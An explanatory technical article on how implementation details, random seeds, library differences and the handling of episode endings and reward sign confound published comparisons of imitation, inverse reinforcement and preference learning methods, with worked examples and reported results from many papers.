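# How implementation details confound published comparisons of reward learning methods

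## What is being compared, and what counts as an implementation detail?

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what an AI system should do from people's demonstrations of a task or their judgments about which of two behaviors is better. It includes imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning. It is useful because nobody can write down a satisfactory formula for good driving or a helpful answer, but many people can drive, and most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Researchers developed many of the methods on simulated robots and video games, and AI companies now use methods derived from them to train chatbots.

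A typical reward learning paper proposes a method and supports it with a table of benchmark scores in which the new method ranks first. How well the table supports the method depends on what differed between the rows besides the method itself.

### States, policies and returns

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the environment is in some state $s_t$. For a simulated robot the state is a list of joint angles and velocities. The system takes an action $a_t$, such as a set of forces on the joints, and the environment responds with a new state and a number, the reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that picks the action. It is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as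 a fall or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode of $T$ steps, often with later rewards discounted:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Language models fit the same scheme with a few changes, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the episode normally ends after that single action, so discounting isn't needed.

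In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function. Reward learning methods start without one and differ in how they replace it.

### Five ways to learn from people

Behavioral cloning does without a reward altogether. It treats each demonstration as a set of labeled examples, with the expert's action as the correct answer in each state, and fits the policy by supervised learning:

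$$\max_\pi \sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{demonstrations}} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) say that behavioral cloning is often unreliable because its errors compound. A small mistake takes the policy into a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to make another.

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert was pursuing some reward and searches for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning on that function then produces a policy. The search has no unique answer, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Each method therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the candidates. Many methods also retrain a policy repeatedly as the candidate reward changes, so they contain a complete reinforcement learning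 algorithm with all its settings.

Adversarial imitation trains two networks against each other. One is the discriminator, a classifier whose output $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a state and action came from the expert and not from the policy. Its training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)\right]$$

The policy trains by reinforcement learning on a reward that increases with $D$, so the reward is highest when the discriminator classifies the policy's behavior as the expert's. Policy and discriminator updates alternate. The best-known versions are GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), with the reward $-\log(1-D)$, and AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), with $\log D - \log(1-D)$. At $D = 0.5$, the GAIL reward is about 0.69 and the AIRL reward is zero, which matters when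 episodes vary in length. The notation also varies between papers. Orsini and colleagues point out that the original GAIL paper uses $D$ for the probability that the behavior is *not* the expert's, so a programmer who combines a formula from one paper with another paper's conventions can accidentally reward the policy for behaving unlike the expert.

Preference comparison needs no demonstrations. People look at two pieces of behavior, two clips of a robot or two responses $y_c$ and $y_r$ to a prompt $x$, and choose one. A reward model $r_\theta$, a network that scores behavior, then learns to agree with the choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one option a logistic function of the difference in reward:

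$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_c)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_c)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of preferring the better option, a gap of 2 to 88%. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r))$ over the recorded choices. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, and the data cannot say where zero lies. Someone has to settle that in the code. Afterwards a reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a policy on the learned reward.

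Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Its starting point is the usual objective for language models, which is to maximize the reward minus a penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before preference training, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Lambert goes through the derivation line by line. The policy that maximizes this objective has a closed form,

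$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Let $h_\pi(x,y)$ stand for the log-ratio $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive when a policy $\pi$ makes a response likelier than the reference model does. Solving for the reward then gives $r = \beta\,(h_{\pi^*} + \log Z)$. The $Z$ term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, and what remains is a loss on the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$:

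$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\{h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_c) - h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_r)\}\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. In its basic form, DPO uses a fixed set of pairs and generates no text during training.

### What a score contains

Suppose a paper reports that an adversarial imitation method scored 3,000 points on a simulated walking robot. The discriminator supplied the reward, but the score also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm that used that reward to train a policy, and on the simulator, which determined the result of each action and when an episode ended. It depends on the learning rates too, and on how many values were tried before they were chosen. Finally, it depends on how the evaluation script reduced the results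 to one number. Orsini and colleagues average ten evaluations spread over the course of training, which favors methods that learn quickly. Evaluating only the final policy would penalize slower methods less.

Language model evaluation scores also vary between runs. Lambert reproduces figures from the team behind the open model Olmo 3, which ran the same evaluations repeatedly on 14 models. The standard deviation between runs was 1.48 points on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and 0.25 points on the mathematics test MATH. A one-point gain is therefore well within the noise on GPQA but equal to four standard deviations on MATH.

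The difficulty can be put in a line of algebra. Let $S(m, d)$ be the expected score of method $m$ with details $d$, where $d$ covers everything in the code and setup apart from the method's central idea. A paper compares its new method $A$, with details $a$, to a baseline $B$, with details $b$. Then

$$S(A,a) - S(B,b) = \underbrace{\left[S(A,b) - S(B,b)\right]}_{\text{change the method}} + \underbrace{\left[S(A,a) - S(A,b)\right]}_{\text{change the details}}$$

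The published table contains the left-hand side, but the claim in the abstract is usually about the first bracket. Without a run of $A$ under the baseline's details, the new idea could have produced all of a lead of any size, produced none of it, or lowered the score while better details more than made up for the loss.

An implementation detail is a choice in the code or setup that the method's name and stated contribution do not specify. For example, an implementation of GAIL may or may not rescale the robot's joint angles before they enter the network. A confounder is anything other than the idea under test that differs between two compared methods and affects the score. Many details are not confounders, because both methods share them or because they don't affect the score. What counts as a detail depends on the paper's claim. If a paper's contribution is a new way of rescaling inputs,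 rescaling is the method and the choice of imitation algorithm is a detail.

Details also differ in what they do to a ranking. The scores below are invented.

| Detail | A without | A with | B without | B with | A's lead without | A's lead with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input scaling: helps both equally | 50 | 65 | 40 | 55 | +10 | +10 |
| Reward clipping: helps only B | 50 | 50 | 40 | 48 | +10 | +2 |
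| Wider network: reverses the ranking | 50 | 45 | 40 | 60 | +10 | −15 |

Input scaling is harmless if both methods get it. If B's inventors scale their own inputs but run A without scaling, B wins 55 to 50 and can be published as an improvement, even though it is the inferior method. Reward clipping leaves A ahead but almost eliminates its advantage, so any claim about how much better A is must say whether rewards were clipped. Network width can change which method wins, so the standard remedy of giving both methods identical settings lets whoever picks the width determine the winner. A fair comparison needs either results at several widths or a width tuned for each method, with a report of how much searching the tuning took.

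### The precedent in ordinary reinforcement learning

Researchers first ran into these problems in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. The experiments used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with simple robots such as the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah. The two algorithms that matter most here are trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and its successor, PPO. TRPO improves a policy in small steps, with an explicit limit on the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. PPO replaces that limit with a clipped objective, which takes less computation. It computes the ratio $\rho$ between the new and old probability of each action, and clips the objective so that moving $\rho$ outside a band around 1 brings no further gain.

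Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, varied one factor at a time across four algorithms, with five runs per setting. Their results for network width were much like the last row of the invented table. With two layers of 64 units in the policy network, PPO and the original TRPO code scored about the same on Hopper, at 2,790 and 2,674. With layers of 400 and 300 units, TRPO reached 2,980 and PPO fell to 61. The larger network made PPO's policy updates about 33 times bigger, measured by KL divergence, so the clipping range that suited the small network was no longer suitable.

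Their best-known experiment varied only the seed, the number that fixes a run's randomness. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings, split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant in a t-test ($t = -9.09$, $p = 0.0016$). The paper reports only one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so the result shows that such a split can happen, but not how often. It was still an uncomfortable result for the literature of the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson's group reviewed, their own included, had used five seeds or fewer.

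Henderson and colleagues also found that scores depend on which implementation of an algorithm is used, a problem that more seeds would not have fixed. They ran three public implementations of TRPO with the same hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. On HalfCheetah, the original code scored 1,939, the rllab version 834, and the OpenAI Baselines version 205. On Hopper, the Baselines version scored slightly higher than the other two. The choice of implementation also affects how TRPO compares with PPO. The Baselines version of PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah, about ten times the score of TRPO from the same library. It beat the original TRPO code by only 262 points, less than the standard error on the PPO score alone. PPO's advantage therefore looks larger here when both algorithms come from one library, even though that comparison may seem more careful.

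Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, suggested why. The Baselines code for PPO contained nine "code-level optimizations" that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out and that the matching TRPO code lacked. These included dividing rewards by a running estimate of their spread, normalizing and clipping the robot's observations, a particular way of initializing the network's weights, and lowering the learning rate over time. None of these depends on PPO's clipping idea, and most are easy to add to TRPO. So the team built the two missing combinations, PPO without the optimizations and TRPO with them, and trained at least 80 policies for each average.

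| Policy update | Code-level optimizations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

Readers had been comparing the bottom row with the top one. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, PPO leads by 501 points in that comparison. Switching from TRPO's update rule to PPO's without the optimizations changes the score by −56, and then adding the optimizations raises it by 557. If the optimizations are added to TRPO first, they raise the score by 259 points, and then switching to PPO's update rule raises it by 242. Because the update rule and the optimizations interact, PPO's central idea has no single share of the lead. Its contribution ranges from slightly negative to about half, depending on which change is made first.

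On Humanoid, PPO beats TRPO by 88 points without the optimizations but loses by 224 with them, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. However, according to the paper's appendix, the team searched over combinations of the optimizations for TRPO and added a schedule for its KL limit, while PPO used the configuration that came with Baselines. Some of TRPO's win on Humanoid may therefore reflect better tuning, which would make it an example of the problem under study. A broader and safer finding is that, on all three tasks, the largest effect of the optimizations was about two to four times the largest effect of changing the update rule.

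The optimizations also changed how the algorithm behaved during training. At the start of each update, the new policy equals the old one, so every probability ratio between them is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect on the first step. How far the policy then moves depends as much on the optimizer and learning rate as on clipping. Engstrom and colleagues measured this on Humanoid and found that ratios regularly left the permitted band with or without the optimizations. Both versions are called PPO, but the KL divergence between successive policies kept rising during training in the plain version, while in the full version it peaked halfway through and then fell.

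A larger survey of such choices, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), followed within weeks. It drew on more than 250,000 experiments in five robot-control environments. One surprising result was how much performance depended on the policy's initial action distribution, a setting few readers would think to ask about.

All of this was public by 2020, but mature libraries still had not converged by 2025. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran PPO from five popular libraries on 56 Atari video games, five times per game, with hyperparameters matched to the original publication. Three implementations beat a professional human tester in half of their runs, while the other two did so in fewer than 15%. The maintainers of one weak performer, Tianshou, traced the problem to a misleading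 code example in their own repository, the kind a researcher might copy when setting up a baseline.

Even the three good implementations differed significantly on nine games. On Atlantis, Baselines averaged about 2.09 million points, while the other two averaged 0.88 and 0.95 million. Baselines scored higher because a default in a supporting package let its episodes run longer. With the same cap on episode length, its score fell to 0.85 million, and the differences disappeared on Atlantis and two more of the nine games. Hundal and colleagues also used a different library's code to repeat a 2017 study that had recommended settings for another algorithm, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). Two of the three recommendations they checked did not hold up. They counted 23 papers published between 2017 and 2024 that treated implementations as interchangeable.

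Practice on seeds has improved more. According to the review *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), 5 to 20 runs are now standard, though it remains hard to separate a method's contribution from tuning and implementation. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three seeds did not settle the order of the methods. Averaged over tasks, the confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 22% with five, after which further seeds helped little on most tasks. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs had happened to agree. Running enough seeds reduces the uncertainty due to chance but does not reduce the effect of a confounder, so a narrow interval around a confounded difference makes a wrong conclusion look more certain.

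Reward learning inherits these problems because most of its methods contain a reinforcement learning algorithm. The original AIRL experiments trained policies with TRPO. When Orsini and colleagues tested AIRL's components, their code did not support TRPO, so they used PPO and other algorithms and noted the substitution. The learned reward adds further difficulties. In adversarial imitation, the discriminator has its own learning rate, architecture and regularization scheme, and the reward it supplies keeps changing while the policy trains on it.

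## How does the way an episode ends bias a comparison?

Code that trains a policy on a learned reward has to assign some value to the time after an episode ends. Most code assigns zero, usually because the loop that adds up the rewards stops there. This is harmless in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the programmer who writes the reward function knows that no reward follows a fall or a finish and can choose the rewards accordingly. Nobody chooses a learned reward this way, so whether zero is better or worse than carrying on depends on the sign of the rewards that the formula happens to produce.

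*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the way an episode ends can determine results in adversarial imitation. The sign of the learned reward pushes the agent toward longer or shorter episodes regardless of what the expert did, an effect called termination bias.

### Why zero is not neutral

Split a learned reward into a constant $c$ and a part that varies with behavior. Over an episode of $T$ steps the constant contributes

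$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t c = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

If all episodes have the same length, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at each step changes every policy's return by the same amount and cannot affect which policy is best. If the policy can influence the episode length $T$, a positive constant favors long episodes and a negative one favors short ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 0.69$, the constant adds 6.6 to the discounted return of a 10-step episode and 69.0 to that of a 1,000-step episode. With $c = -0.69$, it subtracts these amounts, so the constant alone favors a robot that ends the episode by falling over after 10 steps.

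The reward formulas in common use differ in exactly this respect:

| Reward | Sign | At D = 0.1 | At D = 0.5 | At D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$, usual in GAIL | never negative | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| $\log D$, a common variant | never positive | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$, used in AIRL | either | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three increase with $D$, so each gives a higher reward to whichever of two actions looks more like the expert's. But they differ in whether a mediocre step scores higher than no step at all.

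### The three-state example

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small environment. Each episode starts in state $s_1$, where the only move is to $s_2$. From $s_2$ the policy can return to $s_1$ or move to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert reaches the goal in two steps, while a second policy returns to $s_1$ once and takes four.

A fully trained discriminator outputs the expert's share of the visits to each state and action, that is, the expert's frequency divided by the sum of both frequencies. The move from $s_1$ to $s_2$ makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the looping policy's, so $D = 1/2$. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the looping policy's, so $D = 2/3$. The expert never goes back, so $D = 0$ there. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$, in natural logarithms, the three moves earn 0.693, 1.099 and 0. At a discount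 of 0.99 the returns are

$$R_{\text{expert}} = 0.693 + 0.99 \times 1.099 \approx 1.78$$

$$R_{\text{loop}} = 0.693 + 0.99 \times 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.693 + 0.99^3 \times 1.099 \approx 2.44$$

The detour wins, even though the discriminator is perfect and gives the backward step nothing. Going back costs only a short delay, and it lets the policy collect the first reward a second time. (The paper prints the rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base rescales both returns equally, so the detour still wins.)

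For the direct path to earn the higher return, the first reward would have to be less than $(1-\gamma^2)/\gamma$ times the second, which is about 2% at this discount. It is actually 63%, and at that ratio the discount would have to be below about 0.73, far from the values people use. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) derives a similar threshold for a path of any length. It assumes an ideal discriminator that gives a fixed positive reward for the expert's action and zero for any other. A policy that follows the expert to the last step before the goal and then forever alternates between wrong and right actions beats the expert once $\gamma \geq 1 - \gamma^2$, or $\gamma$ above about 0.618.

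The example shows that a correct discriminator can supply a reward that pushes the policy away from the expert. It doesn't show where training would end up, because in real training the discriminator would keep changing as the policy changed.

### Good scores without demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues then tested a reward that used no expert data. They replaced the trained discriminator with one that output 0.5 for every state and action, so each step earned a reward of 0.69. A policy trained on this constant reward scored about 1,000 points on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioral cloning, which was trained on expert demonstrations.

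Hopper's scoring probably explains the number. The environment gives one point for every step the robot stays upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that merely avoids falling scores about 1,000. The setup also partly explains the win over behavioral cloning. Following the GAIL paper, the team kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make imitation harder, and they mention that cloning competes with GAIL when it gets complete demonstrations. Still, any method whose reward had the right sign could reach a third of expert performance.

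The same positive reward, $-\log(1-D)$ with zero after the episode ends, failed completely on tasks where the expert's aim was to finish. A simulated Kuka robot arm had to reach a chosen block in as few frames as possible, or push one block against another. People wearing virtual reality headsets supplied 600 complete demonstrations. The team's own method learned the behavior quickly, and they attribute the difference to how it treats the end of an episode. However, their pseudocode for the full method also uses the reward that can take either sign, so the two runs may have differed in their reward as well.

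Negative rewards can instead encourage a policy to end the episode quickly. Jena and colleagues trained policies in small grid worlds, including a room where the episode ended only when the policy reached the goal. With $\log D$ as the reward and the discriminator's output $D$ fixed at 0.5, the policy reached the goal in every test episode despite learning nothing from the expert. In another grid world, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. The policy trained with the same constant reward went to the nearest door, which was only sometimes the red one.

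An experiment in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) shows most clearly how this affects a comparison. It used an existing implementation of GAIL with PPO and changed only the reward formula within each task. Each run had five expert demonstrations, and a score of 1 is roughly the expert's level.

| Reward | Ant | Hopper | Walker2d | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
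|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 1.10 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| $\log D$ | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

In the first four tasks, an episode can end early because the robot falls or gets into a bad position. HalfCheetah and Reacher always run for their full length, so the choice of formula makes almost no difference there. A paper comparing GAIL's usual reward with AIRL's on Hopper could therefore report that GAIL is far better, even if the whole margin came from one line of code. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) found in *DERAIL* that some implementations of GAIL are biased in opposite directions, so knowing that a paper used GAIL is not enough to tell which way its results are biased.

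Wang concludes that the positive reward is good enough for typical control tasks and that the bias toward survival may be less widespread than people thought. That inference is weak because four of the tasks punish falling, two have a fixed length, and none resembles the Kuka tasks, where an expert succeeds by stopping early.

Performance also depends on more than the reward's sign. Wang also tried $e^D$, which is always at least 1. It failed on Ant and scored 0.24 on Walker2d, although three other positive formulas matched the expert on both. Wang suspects that $e^D$ gives too much reward to steps that look nothing like the expert's, which hurts learning early in training.

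### Learning a reward for the time after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to make the time after the end visible to the discriminator. When an episode ends, the environment moves to an absorbing state, an artificial state that leads only to itself. In the code this is one extra number in the observation, set to 1 in the absorbing state and 0 otherwise, with all the other numbers set to zero. The discriminator sees absorbing states in the demonstrations and in the policy's episodes, and learns a reward for them as it does for any other state. The return from the last real step, $T$, becomes

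$$r(s_T, a_T) + \gamma\, r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^2\, r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^3\, r_{\text{abs}} + \cdots$$

where $r_{\text{abs}}$ is the learned reward for one step in the absorbing state. If the expert's episodes usually end and the policy's do not, absorbing states look expert-like and ending earns a high reward. If the expert never falls, only the policy's episodes contain absorbing states, so $D$ is low there. Under $\log D$ or $\log D - \log(1-D)$, a fall then costs a long series of large penalties, and ending early stops being an escape from negative rewards.

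Adding one absorbing step to the end of each path, as the team's algorithm does, reverses the result of the three-state example. Each step is now a third of the expert's path and a fifth of the looping policy's, so $D$ becomes 5/11 for the first move and 5/8 for both the goal move and the absorbing state. The last two earn 0.98 each. Since the absorbing state repeats forever, its value is $0.98/(1-0.99)$, or about 98. The direct path reaches it two steps sooner and now returns 97.7, compared with 96.4 for the detour.

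Nearly all of the return now comes from a single learned value, which may be a weakness. The absorbing-state terms add up to $\gamma\, r_{\text{abs}}/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ an error of 0.1 in the absorbing state's reward changes the return by 9.9. Kostrikov and colleagues tried using this closed form and found it much less stable than letting the reinforcement learning algorithm estimate the value step by step. Orsini and colleagues later varied the treatment of absorbing states along with many other choices.

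Jena and colleagues raise further objections. Adding an absorbing state means modifying the environment, which isn't always possible, least of all with a physical robot. In their own version of the method, which used PPO instead of the original off-policy algorithm, training was also slower than with plain GAIL. The objection they tested most directly concerns tasks that can end in more than one way. With a single absorbing state, touching lava and reaching the goal lead to the same place, and if most of the return comes from that place, the difference between the two routes can get lost. Their success rates, from 20 test episodes for each of three seeds, were:

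| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Four doors | Two doors in order | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $\log D$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The first two tasks can end early only in success, while the other three can also end in failure. On the four-door task, the absorbing-state method does far worse than $\log D$ and $\log D - \log(1-D)$, and about as well as picking a door at random. Smaller gaps in the table, such as 0.93 against 0.97, mean little with three seeds. A separate absorbing state for each kind of ending might solve the problem, but someone would have to label the endings as success or failure, which is much of what the method is supposed to learn from the expert.

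The problem also occurs in methods without a discriminator. IQ-Learn (2021) learns a Q-function, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there. It recovers the reward as $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state. When the next state ends the episode, the code drops the second term, which in effect sets the absorbing state's value to zero.

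*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) restored the missing term. It pushes rewards toward a fixed maximum on the expert's data and a fixed minimum on the policy's, so the absorbing state's value is $r_{\text{abs}}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\text{abs}}$ is the maximum for the expert and the minimum for the policy. The same closed form was unstable in the earlier work. Fixed targets probably help because the formula no longer multiplies the errors of a changing discriminator by 99.

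A test on Humanoid, a simulated human body, shows the mechanism directly. The rewards ran from −2 to 2 and the discount was 0.99, so the lowest possible value was −200. With the correction, the Q-function gave steps that ended an episode a value near −200, and the robot learned the task. Without it, those steps had average values between −2 and −6, and some seeds failed. In the seeds that failed, ordinary steps had an average value close to or below that of steps that ended the episode, so the Q-function gave staying up little or no advantage over falling.

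Al-Hafez and colleagues also suggest that the missing term explains why one version of IQ-Learn does poorly on Walker2d and Hopper, where falls are common, but they did not isolate the effect on those tasks. They explain in their appendix that both tasks are so easy that the treatment of absorbing states makes no visible difference to their own method, so the Humanoid result is much better evidence.

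### Rewards that can take either sign

Changing the formula is less work than changing the environment. Jena and colleagues propose $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as a neutral reward and support it with another idealized argument. Suppose the discriminator gives a reward of $R$ for the expert's action and $-R$ for any other. A policy that loops between a wrong action and a right one loses $R$ and then regains only $\gamma R$, so each loop lowers its return. Ending the episode early with a wrong action also earns less than following the expert, because the policy earns at most as much as the expert before the last step and then gets $-R$ where the expert gets $R$.

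That argument compares the expert with a policy that can already follow the expert nearly to the end, which a new policy cannot do. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's behavior from the expert's, so $D$ is low almost everywhere the policy goes, and a reward formula that can take either sign is negative in practice. At $D = 0.1$, each step gives a reward of about −2.2. With a discount of 0.99, a 10-step episode returns about −21 and a 100-step episode about −139. Kostrikov and colleagues report that policies trained this way commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. Recovery can be difficult because a robot that falls at once rarely reaches states where the reward is positive.

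This would explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. The neutral reward did best in the grid worlds, where the team had 1,000 expert episodes of about 10 steps each. In Wang's experiments, with five demonstrations, it scored zero on Hopper and Walker2d, which require hundreds of steps of balance. The learning algorithm also matters. On BipedalWalker, the neutral reward did poorly with PPO but matched the best formulas with TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm that reuses old experience, while $\log D$ failed with both.

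### Making every episode the same length

The bias disappears if the policy cannot affect the length of an episode, because the constant part of the reward then adds the same amount to every return. The open-source library imitation, which implements reward learning algorithms, recommends this setup for all evaluations. By default, it stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, AIRL or preference comparison on episodes of varying length. Behavioral cloning is exempt because it learns from individual steps and never adds up rewards over an episode.

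The maintainers also argue that the way an episode ends can reveal the task. A designer who ends an episode when a pole tips over has already indicated that the goal is to keep it upright. On CartPole, the pole-balancing task, and MountainCar, where a car must reach a hilltop, a method needs to learn only whether the reward is positive or negative. Learned absorbing-state rewards correct the bias but let every method exploit this hint, so all of them can score well without learning much from the expert. If the maintainers are right, even an unbiased ranking on such a task is weak evidence of how the methods would perform on tasks whose endings reveal less.

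The seals package provides tools for converting tasks to fixed-length episodes. Its *User Guide* describes a suite with versions of the standard MuJoCo tasks that remove side channels such as episode boundaries. For other environments, seals' *Utilities* include a wrapper that moves to an absorbing state when the episode would have ended and keeps running. By default, the wrapper repeats the last observation. This equalizes episode lengths but may still reveal some of the same information, since the point where the observation stops changing shows when the designer's stopping rule applied.

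Fixed-length episodes slow reinforcement learning because the robot spends more time in situations it can no longer affect. A robot that falls at step 20 of a 1,000-step episode, for example, spends the other 980 steps on the floor. Scores from fixed-length episodes are also hard to compare with older published ones. The maintainers of imitation accept some exceptions, including research on the bias itself and tasks where the stopping rule is trivial but the target behavior is complex. Their example is a robot whose episode ends if it falls but whose task is to solve a Rubik's cube. They ask anyone who uses such a setup to disclose it prominently.

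Preference learning needs the same care because the Bradley–Terry model leaves the constant part of the reward undetermined, and that constant affects behavior when episodes vary in length.

### Choosing the sign by hand

Much recent work in robotics chooses the sign of the reward to suit the task. In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) used inverse reinforcement learning to improve pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot model, on six simulated manipulation tasks. Their initial reward was positive for the expert's actions in familiar states, negative for other actions in those states, and zero in unfamiliar states. They explain that because success ends the episode, a positive reward would lead the robot to delay finishing so it could collect more reward. They therefore subtracted the highest reward found in the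 demonstrations and clipped any remaining positive values to zero. On Threading, which requires a precise insertion, success rose from 14% to 92%.

A negative reward is reasonable here because the robot can end an episode early only by succeeding. However, the method also receives two things that the demonstrations do not contain, a signal that the task is complete and a reward that favors completing it. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is fair in this respect because those baselines received the same signal and, on most of the tasks, a reward of −1 per step. It would be unfair to compare the method with an imitation method that lacked the signal.

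Walking robots need a reward of the opposite sign. In *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025), the discriminator's reward for legged locomotion is between 0 and 1, so it includes a survival bonus wherever a fall ends the episode. Other recent projects use the general remedies. *TAD* (2026), on compressing large robot policies into smaller ones, converts the discriminator's output into a reward that can be positive or negative. *RAPID* (2025), on fast drone flight, adopts the LS-IQ treatment of absorbing states. In *TW-CRL* (2025), an inverse reinforcement learning method, a policy that reaches the goal stays there until the episode ends, so success does not shorten the episode.

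Early endings can distort learning even when no reward formula is involved. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) studies contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a network learns which future states an action tends to lead to. If failures cut some episodes short, the network learns only from the futures that occurred and overestimates risky actions. The paper proposes weighting each action by its chance of survival to correct this.

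### A time limit is not an ending

So far an ending has meant an event in the task, such as a fall or a success. Episodes also stop because a clock runs out, and code that treats the two alike introduces another error. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two situations. If the task really lasts a fixed time, the remaining time belongs in the policy's input, because the best action near the end may differ from the best action earlier. With that input, their simulated Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, like a sprinter at the finish line. If the limit exists only to restart training from fresh positions, the robot would have gone on earning rewards, and the code should include an estimate of them. For a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the training target is

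$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended} \\ r + \gamma \hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{v}(s')$ is the current estimate of the value of $s'$. Using this estimate in place of rewards that the robot never collected is called bootstrapping. Without it, the same posture has a high value in the middle of an episode and none at the time limit, and the network learns an inaccurate average of the two. With it, a Hopper policy that trained only on 200-step episodes went on to hop for at least a million steps.

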